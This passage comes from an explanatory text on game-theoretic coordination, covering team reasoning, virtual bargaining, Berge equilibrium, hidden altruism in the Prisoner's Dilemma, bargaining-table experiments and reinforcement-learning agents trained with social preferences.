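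Player 1 might assume that player 2 is equally likely to choose either action, which would make High the better choice. Colman and colleagues object that if this argument were valid, player 2 would anticipate it and choose High for certain, so the assumption would be false. This hardly counts against High, which is an even better reply to someone who is certain to choose it, but it does refute the assumption, so player 1 still lacks a justified belief to start from.

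### The case for team reasoning

Team reasoning starts from a different question. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, credits the theory to Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, who developed it separately. Applied to Hi-Lo, the argument runs as follows:

1. Players can ask "What should we do?" as well as "What should I do?"
2. If one combination of actions is best for the group, that is what the group should do.
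3. A player who reasons as a member of the group should do their part in what the group should do.
4. In Hi-Lo, the best combination for the group is that both choose High.
5. Therefore a player who reasons as a member of the group should choose High.

None of the premises is about what player 1 expects player 2 to do, so there is no infinite regress of expectations. The group compares four combinations of actions, and one is better for everyone than the other three.

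Premise 4 is harder to replace in games where no outcome is best for everyone, because we then need to know what the group wants. Colman and colleagues use the total payoff. By this standard, the hunters should both hunt stag. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma should both cooperate, for a total of 6 instead of 4, although each could gain by defecting. In the film games every match totals 4, so the theory doesn't select one. It selects the middle film, M, only if the group also values equality.

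A player with λ = 1 also ranks outcomes by their total payoff, but still asks which action is best given what the other player will do. In Hi-Lo that player has to estimate p before choosing, while a team reasoner with the same ranking does not. The two differ in how they get from preferences to a choice, so team reasoning isn't another kind of social preference. It also goes beyond the group ranking in Stirling's conditional game theory, because premise 3 requires members to act on what is best for the group.

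Hein Duijf disputes this separation in *Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning*, arguing that we can view team reasoning as a particular kind of payoff transformation, a change in the players' utilities. The simplest such change in Hi-Lo gives player 1 a utility of 1 for High and 0 for Low, whatever player 2 does, so High is always best. But if player 2 chooses Low, player 1 would still rather choose High than match, which makes little sense as concern for anyone's payoff. The same method could reproduce any theory that predicts each player's action, so the new utilities record the conclusion of team reasoning without explaining it.

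### Objections to team reasoning

The argument applies only to players who think of themselves as members of a group. Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that choosing High can be rational if a player identifies with the group. They don't claim that every rational player must identify with it, and a player who doesn't still faces the original problem. A defender can reply that ordinary game theory also makes an assumption about who is deciding. Colman and colleagues treat individual reasoning as a special case in which the team has one member.

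A second worry is that the other player may not be reasoning as a team member. One response is to choose a group plan that allows for this. Suppose that each hunter in the Stag Hunt follows the plan with probability ω and otherwise hunts hare. A plan to hunt stag gives an expected total payoff of 8ω² + 6ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)², while a plan to hunt hare gives 6. Hunting stag is the better plan only when ω is above 3/4. In Hi-Lo, High is always the better plan if players who don't follow it choose at random, but if they always choose Low, it is better only when ω is above 2/3.

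This response works less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only one player cooperates, that player receives 0 and the other receives 4, the same total as when both defect. Team reasoners who chose the plan with the highest total payoff would therefore cooperate however unlikely they were to meet another team reasoner. They would need a different objective to protect themselves from exploitation.

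Team reasoning offers an explanation of why players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium in Hi-Lo. Harsanyi and Selten got the right answer without group reasoning, by assuming that rational players choose such an equilibrium. But as Colman and colleagues point out, Harsanyi and Selten adopted this principle reluctantly and acknowledged that it doesn't explain why players should follow it.

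Level-k theory is a more serious rival. It assumes that level-0 players choose naively, level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players choose at random in Hi-Lo, everyone at a higher level chooses High. The theory makes the same prediction as team reasoning, using only individual best replies. But this prediction depends on how level-0 players are assumed to choose. If they chose High less than a third of the time, everyone above them would choose Low.

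Other games can distinguish between the two theories. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with three unlabelled options, where matching pays each player 10 on the first, 10 on the second or 9 on the third. If level-0 players choose the 10s, players at higher levels do too, and they often fail to match. Two players who choose between the 10s at random receive only 5 each on average. Team reasoners can see that the option paying 9 is the only one of its kind, and both choose it. Experiments with variants of this game suggest that most people can reason in both ways, and that details of the game influence which they use.

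### Virtual bargaining

Players who don't identify with a group could instead ask what they would agree to if they were able to talk. Nick Chater and others call this virtual bargaining. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, set it out in steps, which for two players are:

1. An agreement is a combination of strategies, one for each player.
2. A player's worst payoff from an agreement is the lower of two amounts: what they receive if the other player keeps to it, and what they receive if they keep to it while the other switches to a selfish best reply.
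3. An agreement is feasible if neither player could raise their own worst payoff by changing strategy alone.
4. Each player's fallback is their lowest worst payoff in any feasible agreement.
5. The players choose the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. This is Nash's rule for bargaining.

In the film game with a middle option, nobody gains by abandoning a match, so a player's worst payoff from a match is simply its payoff. If we leave out agreements to randomise, the feasible agreements are the three matches, and each player's fallback is 1:

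| Agreement | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both see M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both see B | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The players would agree on M. The result doesn't depend on the exact fallback, provided that it is the same for both. If it is d, the product is (2 − d)² for M and (3 − d)(1 − d) for either of the other films, so M's product is always larger by 1. Selfish players can thus reach the compromise if each expects the other to imagine the same negotiation.

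Without the middle film, A and B tie. Melkonyan and colleagues accept that players can't reliably form a tacit agreement when the outcome of the imagined bargaining is unclear. The rule selects High in Hi-Lo and hunting stag together in the Stag Hunt. The second result seems too easy. The worst payoff from agreeing to hunt stag is 4, because the other hunter's best reply is also to hunt stag. This leaves out the danger that the other hunter will play safe, which is the main reason to hesitate.

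In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an agreement to cooperate has a worst payoff of 0, because the other player's best reply is to defect. The only feasible agreement is for both to defect. Virtual bargainers keep their individual objectives, so they do not cooperate just because their total payoff would be higher.

Cooperation can become the better agreement when the game is repeated. Suppose that two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma four times and agree to cooperate until someone defects. The other player's selfish best reply is to defect only in the last round, so the worst payoff is 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9, compared with 8 for defecting throughout. But this works only if the players treat the original agreement as settled. If they imagine a new negotiation before each round, they will agree to defect in the last round, therefore in the third, and so on back to the first.

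In the film games, players have a reason to keep a tacit agreement, because a player who expects the other to go to M does best to go there too. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player would gain by defecting in the last round, so the theory depends on the assumption that people tend to stick to tacit agreements.

### Berge equilibrium

A third approach, Berge equilibrium, keeps individual choice but requires the players to support each other. No player would receive more if the others changed their actions while that player's own action stayed the same. With two players, each chooses the action that is best for the other, given what the other does.

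Colman and colleagues give the example of a jazz lover married to a classical music lover. Each is choosing a recording as an anniversary present for the other, and they will listen to both recordings together. We expect each to buy the other's favourite kind of music, although either spouse would hear more of their own favourite by buying that instead.

They also prove that Berge equilibria in two-player games are easy to find, because they are the Nash equilibria of the game with the players' payoffs swapped in every cell. The swap represents players who care only about each other's payoffs, or a social value orientation of 90°.

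In the Battle of the Sexes, swapping the players' payoffs turns 3, 1 into 1, 3 at film A and 1, 3 into 3, 1 at film B. This is the same game with the players' favourites reversed, and both matches are still equilibria. At (A, A), player 1's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if player 2 went to B instead, and player 2's would fall from 1 to 0 if player 1 did. The players therefore support each other at (A, A), but they also do so at (B, B). In Hi-Lo, swapping equal payoffs leaves the table unchanged, so the concept doesn't select between High and Low.

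The following table compares the three approaches, leaving out randomised choices:

| Game | Team reasoning, using the total payoff | Virtual bargaining | Berge equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Either match | Either match | Both matches |
| With a middle option | Any match | Both see M | All three matches |
| Hi-Lo | Both choose High | Both choose High | Both matches |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag | Both hunt stag | Both hunt stag, both hunt hare |
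| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |

Colman and colleagues report that hunting stag together is the only Berge equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. In their version, a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts stag, so two hare hunters could each help the other by switching to stag. With the payoffs used here, a hare hunter always receives 3, so neither can help the other by switching, and hunting hare together is also a Berge equilibrium.

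Berge equilibrium does best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it selects mutual cooperation. A stricter version, the Berge–Vaisman equilibrium, also requires that each player receive at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. A selfish player can still do better by defecting alone, although Colman and colleagues mistakenly say otherwise. Mutual cooperation meets the requirement because it pays each player 3, and a player can guarantee only 2 by defecting, but a player who defects on a cooperator receives 4.

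### A bargaining experiment on team reasoning

Hi-Lo can't show whether people use team reasoning, because level-k theory also predicts High. The 2025 experiment by Isoni and colleagues used a game in which the two theories predict different choices. As in the pizza night game, two players separately claimed discs on a screen, but here each disc counted on its own. Players received the value of each disc that they alone claimed, and nothing for the others.

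A selfish player can never lose by claiming every disc. Any player above level 0 should therefore claim them all, whatever level-0 players do. If two such players meet, both will receive nothing. Team reasoners should instead look for a way to have exactly one player claim each disc, with the total shared as equally as possible.

The researchers recruited 100 people at the University of East Anglia, who each played 24 games without learning the results until the end. Each game had two, four or eight discs, worth £10 or £11 in total. In 12 games, some discs were nearer to one player than to the other, which suggested a way to divide them. The layout of the other 12 games offered no such clue.

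Between 35 and 63 per cent of participants claimed every disc, depending on the game. More than half did so in only four games, each with just two discs of very unequal value (£8 and £3, or £10 and £1). Most of the other claims were for one of the two shares in the most equal division possible. Forty-one people claimed everything in more than half of their games, and 45 claimed one of these shares in more than half. Only 27 people used the same strategy throughout, so the results don't divide people neatly into two types.

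When the layout suggested a division, discs on a player's own side made up 55.5 per cent of their claims, discs on the other side 32.4 per cent, and discs in the middle the rest. This clue would have raised the average share of the available money that pairs obtained only a little, from 39.6 to 43.4 per cent, because so many people claimed everything.

The results are strong evidence that not everyone chooses a best reply for their own payoff. They are less clear evidence of team reasoning, because altruism could also explain why people left discs for each other. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will claim a particular disc with probability r. If player 1 claims it too, they gain its value with probability 1 − r and deprive player 2 of it with probability r. An altruist should therefore leave it when λ is above (1 − r)/r.

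In a game with two £5 discs, one near each player, 49 people claimed both and 51 claimed one. The researchers' figures imply that about 85 per cent of the 51 chose the nearer disc. Overall, then, about 92 per cent of players claimed the nearer disc and about 57 per cent claimed the farther one. A player who knew these rates would claim only the nearer disc if their λ was between about 0.08 and 0.77, so even mild altruists would behave like team reasoners.

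The matching game without a spatial clue is more informative. Again 49 people claimed both discs and 51 claimed one. If neither disc stood out, each player claimed any given disc about 75 per cent of the time. An altruist who knew this should claim both discs if λ is below about 0.34 and neither if it is higher, but never exactly one. Claiming one at random makes sense for team reasoners, because it gives each disc the best available chance, one half, of having exactly one claimant, and ensures that two players who do this get equal payoffs.

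Inequity aversion is also a poor explanation if people's beliefs are accurate. If α is at least as large as β, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, a player facing these rates should claim both discs in either game. But an inequity-averse player who was sure the other would claim exactly one disc would want to claim only the remaining one, and the experiment did not record beliefs.

The game with discs worth £10 and £1 is a better test. If player 1 is near the £10 disc and claims it, player 2 can claim both discs and still receive £1, while reducing player 1's payoff from £10 to nothing. An inequity-averse player 2 should claim both, but 13 of the 50 people in that position claimed only the £1 disc.

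The experiment can't distinguish team reasoning from virtual bargaining, since an imagined negotiation over two £5 discs would also give each player one. It also can't rule out a habit of taking half, which would lead players to make the same claims without considering what was best for the group.

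## Coordinating without communication when the other's preferences are unknown

When an altruist (λ = 1/2) plays the Battle of the Sexes with a selfish partner, both have a reason to choose the partner's favourite film, because meeting there is risk dominant. This helps only if both know which player is the altruist, and strangers usually don't know that.

Suppose both players have λ = 1/2 and each thinks the other is selfish. Player 1 concludes they should meet at B and goes there, while player 2 concludes they should meet at A and goes there. They miss each other and receive nothing, although each would have gladly seen either film with the other. They would also miss each other if each thought the other was more altruistic, because each would then go to the film they preferred themselves.

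Hidden altruism can also fail to help in the Stag Hunt, since two very altruistic hunters will both hunt hare if each believes the other is cautious and selfish.

Even players with accurate beliefs about people in general can miss each other. Suppose that altruism weights in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each player knows this but not the other's weight. If q is the probability that the other player will insist, and is above 1/4, conceding is better when λ is above (3 − 4q)/(4q − 1). When players in both roles follow the same rule, the equilibrium is for those with λ above about 0.57 to concede and the rest to insist:

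| Pair | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One concedes, one insists | 49% | They see the same film |
| Both insist | 32% | They miss each other |
| Both concede | 19% | They miss each other |

The most altruistic pairs both concede, so they never meet. A convention such as "go to player 1's favourite" would work much better. If players expect each other to follow it, each does best to follow it too, whatever their λ.

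### Private altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies hidden altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player knows their own level of altruism, λ, but has only a belief about the other's. Economists usually assume a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same distribution of types. Hashidate also allows players to hold different beliefs, which may be wrong.

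With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an altruist has to think the other player at least (2 − 2λ)/(1 + λ) likely to cooperate. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

λ ≥ (2 − q)/(2 + q)

Hashidate calls this a cutoff strategy, because a player cooperates if their λ is above a certain level and defects otherwise. The cutoff is 1 for a player who is sure the other will defect, 0.6 for one who thinks either action is equally likely, and 1/3 for one who is sure the other will cooperate.

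The cutoff falls as q rises because fear is greater than temptation in this game. Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector (P − S = 2), and temptation is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator (T − R = 1). With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, temptation is 2 and fear is 1, so the cutoff becomes (1 + q)/(4 − q), which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as the other player's probability of cooperating, q, goes from 0 to 1.

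When fear outweighs temptation, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can coexist with the same payoffs and beliefs about types. Hashidate's example subtracts 2 from every payoff in the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. Altruism weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and everybody knows this. The cutoff for cooperating is 1 if everybody expects defection, so nobody cooperates, and 1/3 if everybody expects cooperation, so everybody does.

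The uncooperative equilibrium in this example is very fragile, however. If everybody expects a share q of the others to cooperate, a share 3q/(2 + q) will do so. An expectation of 10 per cent thus produces 14 per cent, an expectation of 14 per cent produces 20 per cent, and so on towards universal cooperation. The result depends heavily on how altruism is distributed, as we can see by changing the range:

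| Range of λ in the population | Shares who cooperate in equilibrium | If people keep revising their expectations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | None | Any cooperation dies out |
| 1/3 to 1 | None or all | Any expectation of cooperation grows towards all |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | None, half or all | Cooperation spreads to everyone from above half, and dies out from below half |

The cooperative and uncooperative equilibria are both stable only in the last population. In the first, the average λ is 1/2, and two people who both had that weight, and knew it, could sustain cooperation. But the third of the population with λ below 1/3 always defects. Since at most two thirds will cooperate, the minimum λ for cooperating is at least 0.5, so at most half will cooperate. That raises the minimum to at least 0.6, so at most two fifths will cooperate. Repeating this reasoning leaves nobody cooperating.

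The same population does better when temptation outweighs fear. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, about 55 per cent cooperate in the only symmetric equilibrium. Players are less willing to cooperate when they expect others to, which keeps the share who cooperate from moving to 0 or 100 per cent.

Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other. Beliefs matter a great deal, and a mildly altruistic player may cooperate because they are too optimistic about others. But in the fear-dominated game, no belief can lower the level of altruism needed to cooperate below 1/3, so a selfish player defects even when sure that the other will cooperate.

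Hashidate's results for players who know each other's altruism contain an error. Hashidate concludes that when fear outweighs temptation, players cooperate for certain if λ is low, which is false for selfish players. The formula for the randomised equilibrium gives a probability above 1 at these values, and Hashidate treats this as certain cooperation. In fact, no randomised equilibrium exists at these values, and the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. The cutoff rule doesn't depend on this mistake.

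Hashidate also finds several equilibria when players dislike inequality instead of being altruistic. In that example, people's aversion to being ahead, β, is spread evenly between 0 and 3, although the model requires β to be below 1. If β and the aversion to being behind, α, are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is for everybody to defect.

Nobody appears to have tested directly for the two equilibria. In a 2016 experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that Hashidate cites, cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent as the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to 6, with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1. Fear and temptation are equal at a reward of 6, so the rewards tested stopped just short of the region where both equilibria can exist. Hashidate suggests running separate groups in that region to see whether some settle on high cooperation and others on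 low.

### Doubting one's own beliefs

A player who thinks that most people are altruistic may not trust that belief enough to act on it. Hashidate represents such doubt with multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used to describe decisions by people who suspect that their model is wrong. The player starts from a best guess about the distribution of λ and shifts probability towards less altruistic types. A parameter θ measures the player's confidence, and a lower θ means a larger shift. Specifically, the player multiplies the probability of each λ by

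exp(−(T + R − P − S) × λ/θ)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Hashidate's main example has payoffs of T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and a best guess that λ is spread evenly between 1/9 and 1. Cooperation passes Hashidate's test if the player puts at least half the probability on types with λ above 0.43, which is the cutoff for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

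| Confidence, θ | Probability that the other's λ is above 0.43 |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 64% |
| 20 | 57% |
| 10.3 | 50% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 1 | 1% |

Cooperation therefore breaks down when θ falls below about 10.3, even if the best guess is correct. That number has no general meaning, because doubling all the payoffs would double it. Hashidate also acknowledges that the test is an approximation, since it includes the other player's type but not a full analysis of how that player would respond.

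This kind of doubt does not undermine the cooperative equilibrium in the earlier example, where λ lies between 1/3 and 1. Everybody in that range cooperates, so a player who shifts probability from more altruistic types to less altruistic ones still expects cooperation. Cooperation would break down only if players also doubted the range itself and thought some people might be selfish.

The theory predicts that two people with the same altruism and the same beliefs about others will behave differently if one is more confident in those beliefs. Hashidate proposes measuring altruism, beliefs and confidence separately, which would distinguish a lack of generosity from a lack of trust.

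### The bargaining table

In experiments where people have to guess what others will do, they are good at finding focal points when they don't care which outcome they reach. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated Schelling's informal results for such games. Focal points are less effective when people's interests conflict.

Much of the evidence comes from a task called the bargaining table, which the pizza night and team reasoning experiments were based on. Researchers have since used it with language models. Two players separately claim discs on a 9 × 9 grid, and some discs may be nearer to one player than to the other. In the basic version, as in the pizza night game, both receive nothing if they claim the same disc.

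*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the task and found that nearness was a powerful focal point. It helped players coordinate even when their interests conflicted, though less than when their interests did not conflict.

In a later experiment, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, varied what players knew about each other's payoffs. They had 118 students at the University of East Anglia play 30 games with two discs each, without learning any results until the end. Sometimes players knew what each disc was worth to both of them, sometimes only what it was worth to themselves, and sometimes neither. In the last two cases, they knew the two possible values but couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. The researchers calculated how often two randomly paired players would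 coordinate:

| What players knew | Values of the discs | One disc near each player | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, no conflict | £10 and £10 | 80% | 48% |
| Everything, conflict | £10 and £11 | 58% | 47% |
| Everything, conflict | £5 and £16 | 52% | 47% |
| Own values only | £10 and £11 | 52% | 48% |
| Own values only | £5 and £16 | 51% | 47% |
| Neither player's values | £10 and £11 | 64% | 50% |
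| Neither player's values | £5 and £16 | 62% | 46% |

With one disc near each player, a conflict over a single pound reduced coordination from 80 to 58 per cent. These rates understate how much people used closeness as a clue. Players coordinate only 52 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of them claim the near disc and the rest claim the far one, and 68 per cent of the time when 80 per cent claim the near disc.

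A focal point can also make coordination less likely. In one version of Hi-Lo, both players knew they would each receive £11 if they claimed the far discs and £10 if they claimed the near ones, but 27 per cent claimed only the near disc. Players coordinated 56 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when neither disc was nearer.

### Giving way to someone who isn't insisting

Players often failed to coordinate because they gave way unnecessarily. In one conflict game, one disc was worth £11 to either player and the other £10. When the £11 disc was near one player, 35 per cent of those players claimed only the £10 disc, although the position of the £11 disc favoured them.

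A selfish player at a disadvantage should give way only if they think the other player is more than 52 per cent likely to claim the £11 disc. Altruism hardly changes this threshold, because the two matches are worth almost the same to both players. But only about a fifth of the disadvantaged players claimed the £11 disc, with or without the other one. Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of this, since only 8 per cent of players claimed the far disc alone when both discs were worth £10. Some players in the 2025 team reasoning experiment by Isoni and colleagues also declined an advantage the layout gave them. Many of those who gave way probably expected the other player not to.

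Level-k theory explains how such guesses can go wrong. Suppose that naive players claim the £11 disc 60 per cent of the time because it is worth more. A level-1 player, who expects to face a naive player, expects 0.6 × 10 = £6 from claiming the £10 disc and 0.4 × 11 = £4.40 from claiming the £11 disc, so gives way. If the discs are worth £5 and £16, the same player expects £3 from giving way and £6.40 from insisting, so insists. Two level-1 players therefore fail to coordinate in both games, because both give way in the first and both insist in the second.

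The choices in the 2019 experiment partly fit this pattern. When there was one disc near each player, 42 per cent of those who claimed a single disc chose the more valuable one if the discs were worth £10 and £11, and 54 per cent did if they were worth £5 and £16. But players also claimed the disc near them more often than level-k theory predicts, so Isoni and colleagues think people use both kinds of reasoning.

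Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich had found an even stronger effect in 2008. In their experiment, both players had to choose the same option, and one option had a more prominent label. As Isoni and colleagues report, a payoff difference of only 2 per cent made people coordinate less often than if they had chosen at random. Crawford and his co-authors proposed that people use labels only to break ties, so that even a tiny conflict of interest makes a focal point useless.

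Other experiments show that this claim is too strong. People use the nearness of discs even when their interests conflict, and in other games they have used the players' gender or which player the instructions describe as moving first. They may also find a focal point in the payoffs. In a study by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, players had to match on one of three options. The first two paid (10, 9) and (9, 10). When the third paid (9, 9), 69 per cent chose it despite its lower total payoff, compared with only 5.6 per cent when it paid (9, 8).

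### When players know only their own payoffs

Players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves coordinated slightly less often than players who knew that their interests conflicted. Isoni and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that players who did not know about the conflict would pay more attention to the clue they shared.

Players earned less than they could have because they used private information that couldn't help them coordinate. With values of £5 and £16, 92 per cent of players claimed only the near disc when it was worth £16 to them, but only 26 per cent did so when it was worth £5. Players averaged about £7, but would have averaged £10.50 if everybody had claimed the near disc.

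A selfish player whose near disc is worth £5 and whose far disc is worth £16 should claim the near one only if the other player is at least 76 per cent likely to claim their own near disc. Among players who claimed one disc, only 62 per cent claimed the near one, so going for the £16 disc was reasonable. With values of £10 and £11, the threshold is only 52 per cent, and 67 per cent claimed the near disc. Players who chose the far disc for the extra pound therefore did worse, on average, than if they had chosen the near one.

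Coordination rose to only 62 to 64 per cent when players knew neither their own values nor the other player's. The discs then differed only in position, as in the game with two £10 discs. Yet about 80 per cent of those who claimed one disc chose the near one, compared with 91 per cent when players could be sure there was no conflict. The possibility of a conflict seems to have made some people less willing to rely on the discs' positions.

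### Predicting a partner from their social value orientation

If people differ in how they respond to focal points, an agent could try to predict how its partner will play. Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance in Divergent Interest Tacit Coordination Games*, built such an agent for another version of the bargaining table. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player they assigned it to receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value.

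The researchers first collected 380 decisions from 38 students, who each played ten random boards with up to eight discs. They measured each student's social value orientation and trained a set of decision trees to predict whether a student would choose the focal solution, which assigns every disc to the nearer player. The trees used the student's orientation and five features of the board, such as how clearly the discs were nearer to one player and how much the student would receive under the focal solution.

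The model was right 85 per cent of the time when it included the orientation and 68 per cent when it did not. Students chose the focal solution in only 131 of the 380 cases, so always predicting that they would not choose it would have been right 66 per cent of the time. The features of the board by themselves therefore did little to improve the predictions.

Orientation may matter less than this comparison suggests. Mizrahi and colleagues divided the 380 decisions at random into training and test data, so the same student's decisions could appear in both. Because few students would have exactly the same angle, the model could have used the angle to identify students and predict the same kind of play they had shown on other boards. Testing the model only on students excluded from the training data would have ruled this out.

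The agent chose the focal solution with the same probability that the model predicted for its partner choosing it, and otherwise claimed every disc. The researchers tested the agent on decisions by 93 other students on ten fixed boards. It scored higher on average than the students did against each other. It also outscored three simpler agents. One always chose the focal solution, another always claimed every disc, and the third chose between these according to whether the partner's angle was above 22.5°.

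Mizrahi and colleagues show the scores in box plots but do not state the average gain, and they describe the advantage over the agent that claimed everything as relatively small. They also say the comparison with people was somewhat unfair, because the students knew nothing about their partners' orientation.

The small penalty makes the success of claiming everything less surprising. Let r be the probability that the other player assigns a particular disc to the agent. If the disc is worth 1, claiming it earns r − 0.2(1 − r) on average, while assigning it to the other player earns −0.2r. Claiming is better whenever r is above 1/7. The agent that claimed everything could outscore the one that always chose the focal solution only because students gave up enough of the discs nearer to themselves.

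This also reveals a weakness in the agent's strategy. A student who rejects the focal solution may be claiming every disc or giving too many away. Claiming every disc raises the agent's score against a student who gives discs away, but only adds to the penalties against one who also claims everything. A prediction for each disc would let the agent tell these students apart. Even with the existing prediction, a selfish agent should choose whichever strategy has the higher expected score, since randomising between them can't improve on it.

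The agent also had to be told its partner's orientation, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wilko Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to infer orientation from behaviour, using a method designed for driverless cars. The car watches how another driver moves, estimates the orientation angle that best explains those movements, and uses it to predict the driver's next move. The researchers simulated merging into traffic and turning across oncoming traffic, and also used recordings of human drivers. Taking orientation into account reduced the error in predicting drivers' paths by 25 per cent.

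A better prediction of this kind helps most when one driver has already started to act. A car that detects another driver slowing down can take the gap, whereas partners who choose a film at the same time can't react to each other's choice. If both drivers slow down at once because each expects the other to go first, they fail to coordinate, like the two altruists who went to each other's favourite film, but the drivers can try again.

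## Learning agents trained with social preferences

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards that depend on its actions and those of any other agents. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

The reward from the environment corresponds to the material payoff, x. To give an agent social preferences, a designer instead trains it on a utility, u, such as the agent's own reward plus λ times another agent's reward.

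Mixing rewards differs from giving all the agents one team reward, such as the sum of their individual rewards. Agents with a team reward have identical interests, as in Hi-Lo. With mixed rewards, agents can have different weights, and a designer who controls only one agent can still choose that agent's weight. The two methods are the same when every agent has λ = 1. A team reward also makes learning harder, because an agent receives the same amount whether it or another agent did the work. The agent may then learn to do nothing useful, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

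### Prosocial agents in the Stag Hunt

A learning agent starts with some behaviour and adjusts it, rather than working out a game's equilibria, so the equilibrium it reaches depends partly on where it starts. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction. In a stag hunt, if both hunters begin by hunting stag often enough, each finds that stag gives a higher reward than hare and hunts it more. Both gradually switch to hare if they begin below that threshold.

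Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether changing one agent could make the better result more likely. They trained agents on (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward, where α = 1/2 corresponds to λ = 1. They proved that the basin of attraction of hunting stag grows as either player becomes more altruistic. This fits the fall in the required confidence from 75 to 37.5 per cent at λ = 1.

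They also proved that if one player is altruistic enough, learning can settle only on hunting stag. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, however, that player must give no weight to their own payoff, because a hare hunter receives 3 whatever the partner does. Partial altruism is enough only if a hare hunter receives more when the partner hunts stag.

In simulations of a two-player Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, the effect depended on how the agents were connected. Making only the central agent prosocial in a star-shaped network greatly increased the chance that everybody hunted stag, but one prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to each other.

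Even groups made up entirely of prosocial agents coordinated poorly in a weak-link game, where agents choose how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines the benefit to all. If everybody makes the same low effort, an agent that works harder alone makes itself worse off without helping anyone, so altruism gives it no reason to work harder.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents to play games on a small grid directly from images. In one game, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 to both. Having one prosocial agent helped in this game, because once it waited for plants to mature, its partner easily learned to wait too. Having one helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearer agent. That agent usually met the stag alone, lost points and learned to avoid it before the pair discovered the benefit of hunting together.

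### Public goods and shared resources

Most later studies use two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few others remain nearby, and a bare patch never recovers. Agents in both games can also give up a small amount of reward to fine one another.

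Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents on Fehr and Schmidt's utility function in two games. Because agents earn rewards at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game.

Aversion to being ahead worked best in Cleanup, if enough agents had it. Aversion to being behind did not increase cooperation there, but it worked well in Harvest even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined those who took too much. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion also makes learning easier, because a greedy agent incurs a penalty as soon as it pulls ahead, whereas the damage to the shared resource appears much later.

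McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different social value orientations. Each agent had a target angle and lost utility when the actual division of rewards departed from it. An agent with a target of 45° therefore wanted equal rewards and not, like an altruist with λ = 1, the highest total. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, from which they drew groups of five, and measured the average total reward:

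| Orientations in the population | Variant of Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

The best population in Cleanup was varied, while the best one in Harvest was uniform. Those populations also had different average angles, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. The comparison is fairer among populations with an average of 45°, where the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. An unexpected weakness of uniformly altruistic populations was that a few agents received most of the rewards.

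These studies fixed each agent's preferences in advance. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) instead randomised preferences during training and left agents uncertain about them. Agents learned to reciprocate and form teams in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in more complex environments.

### Combining altruism with fairness

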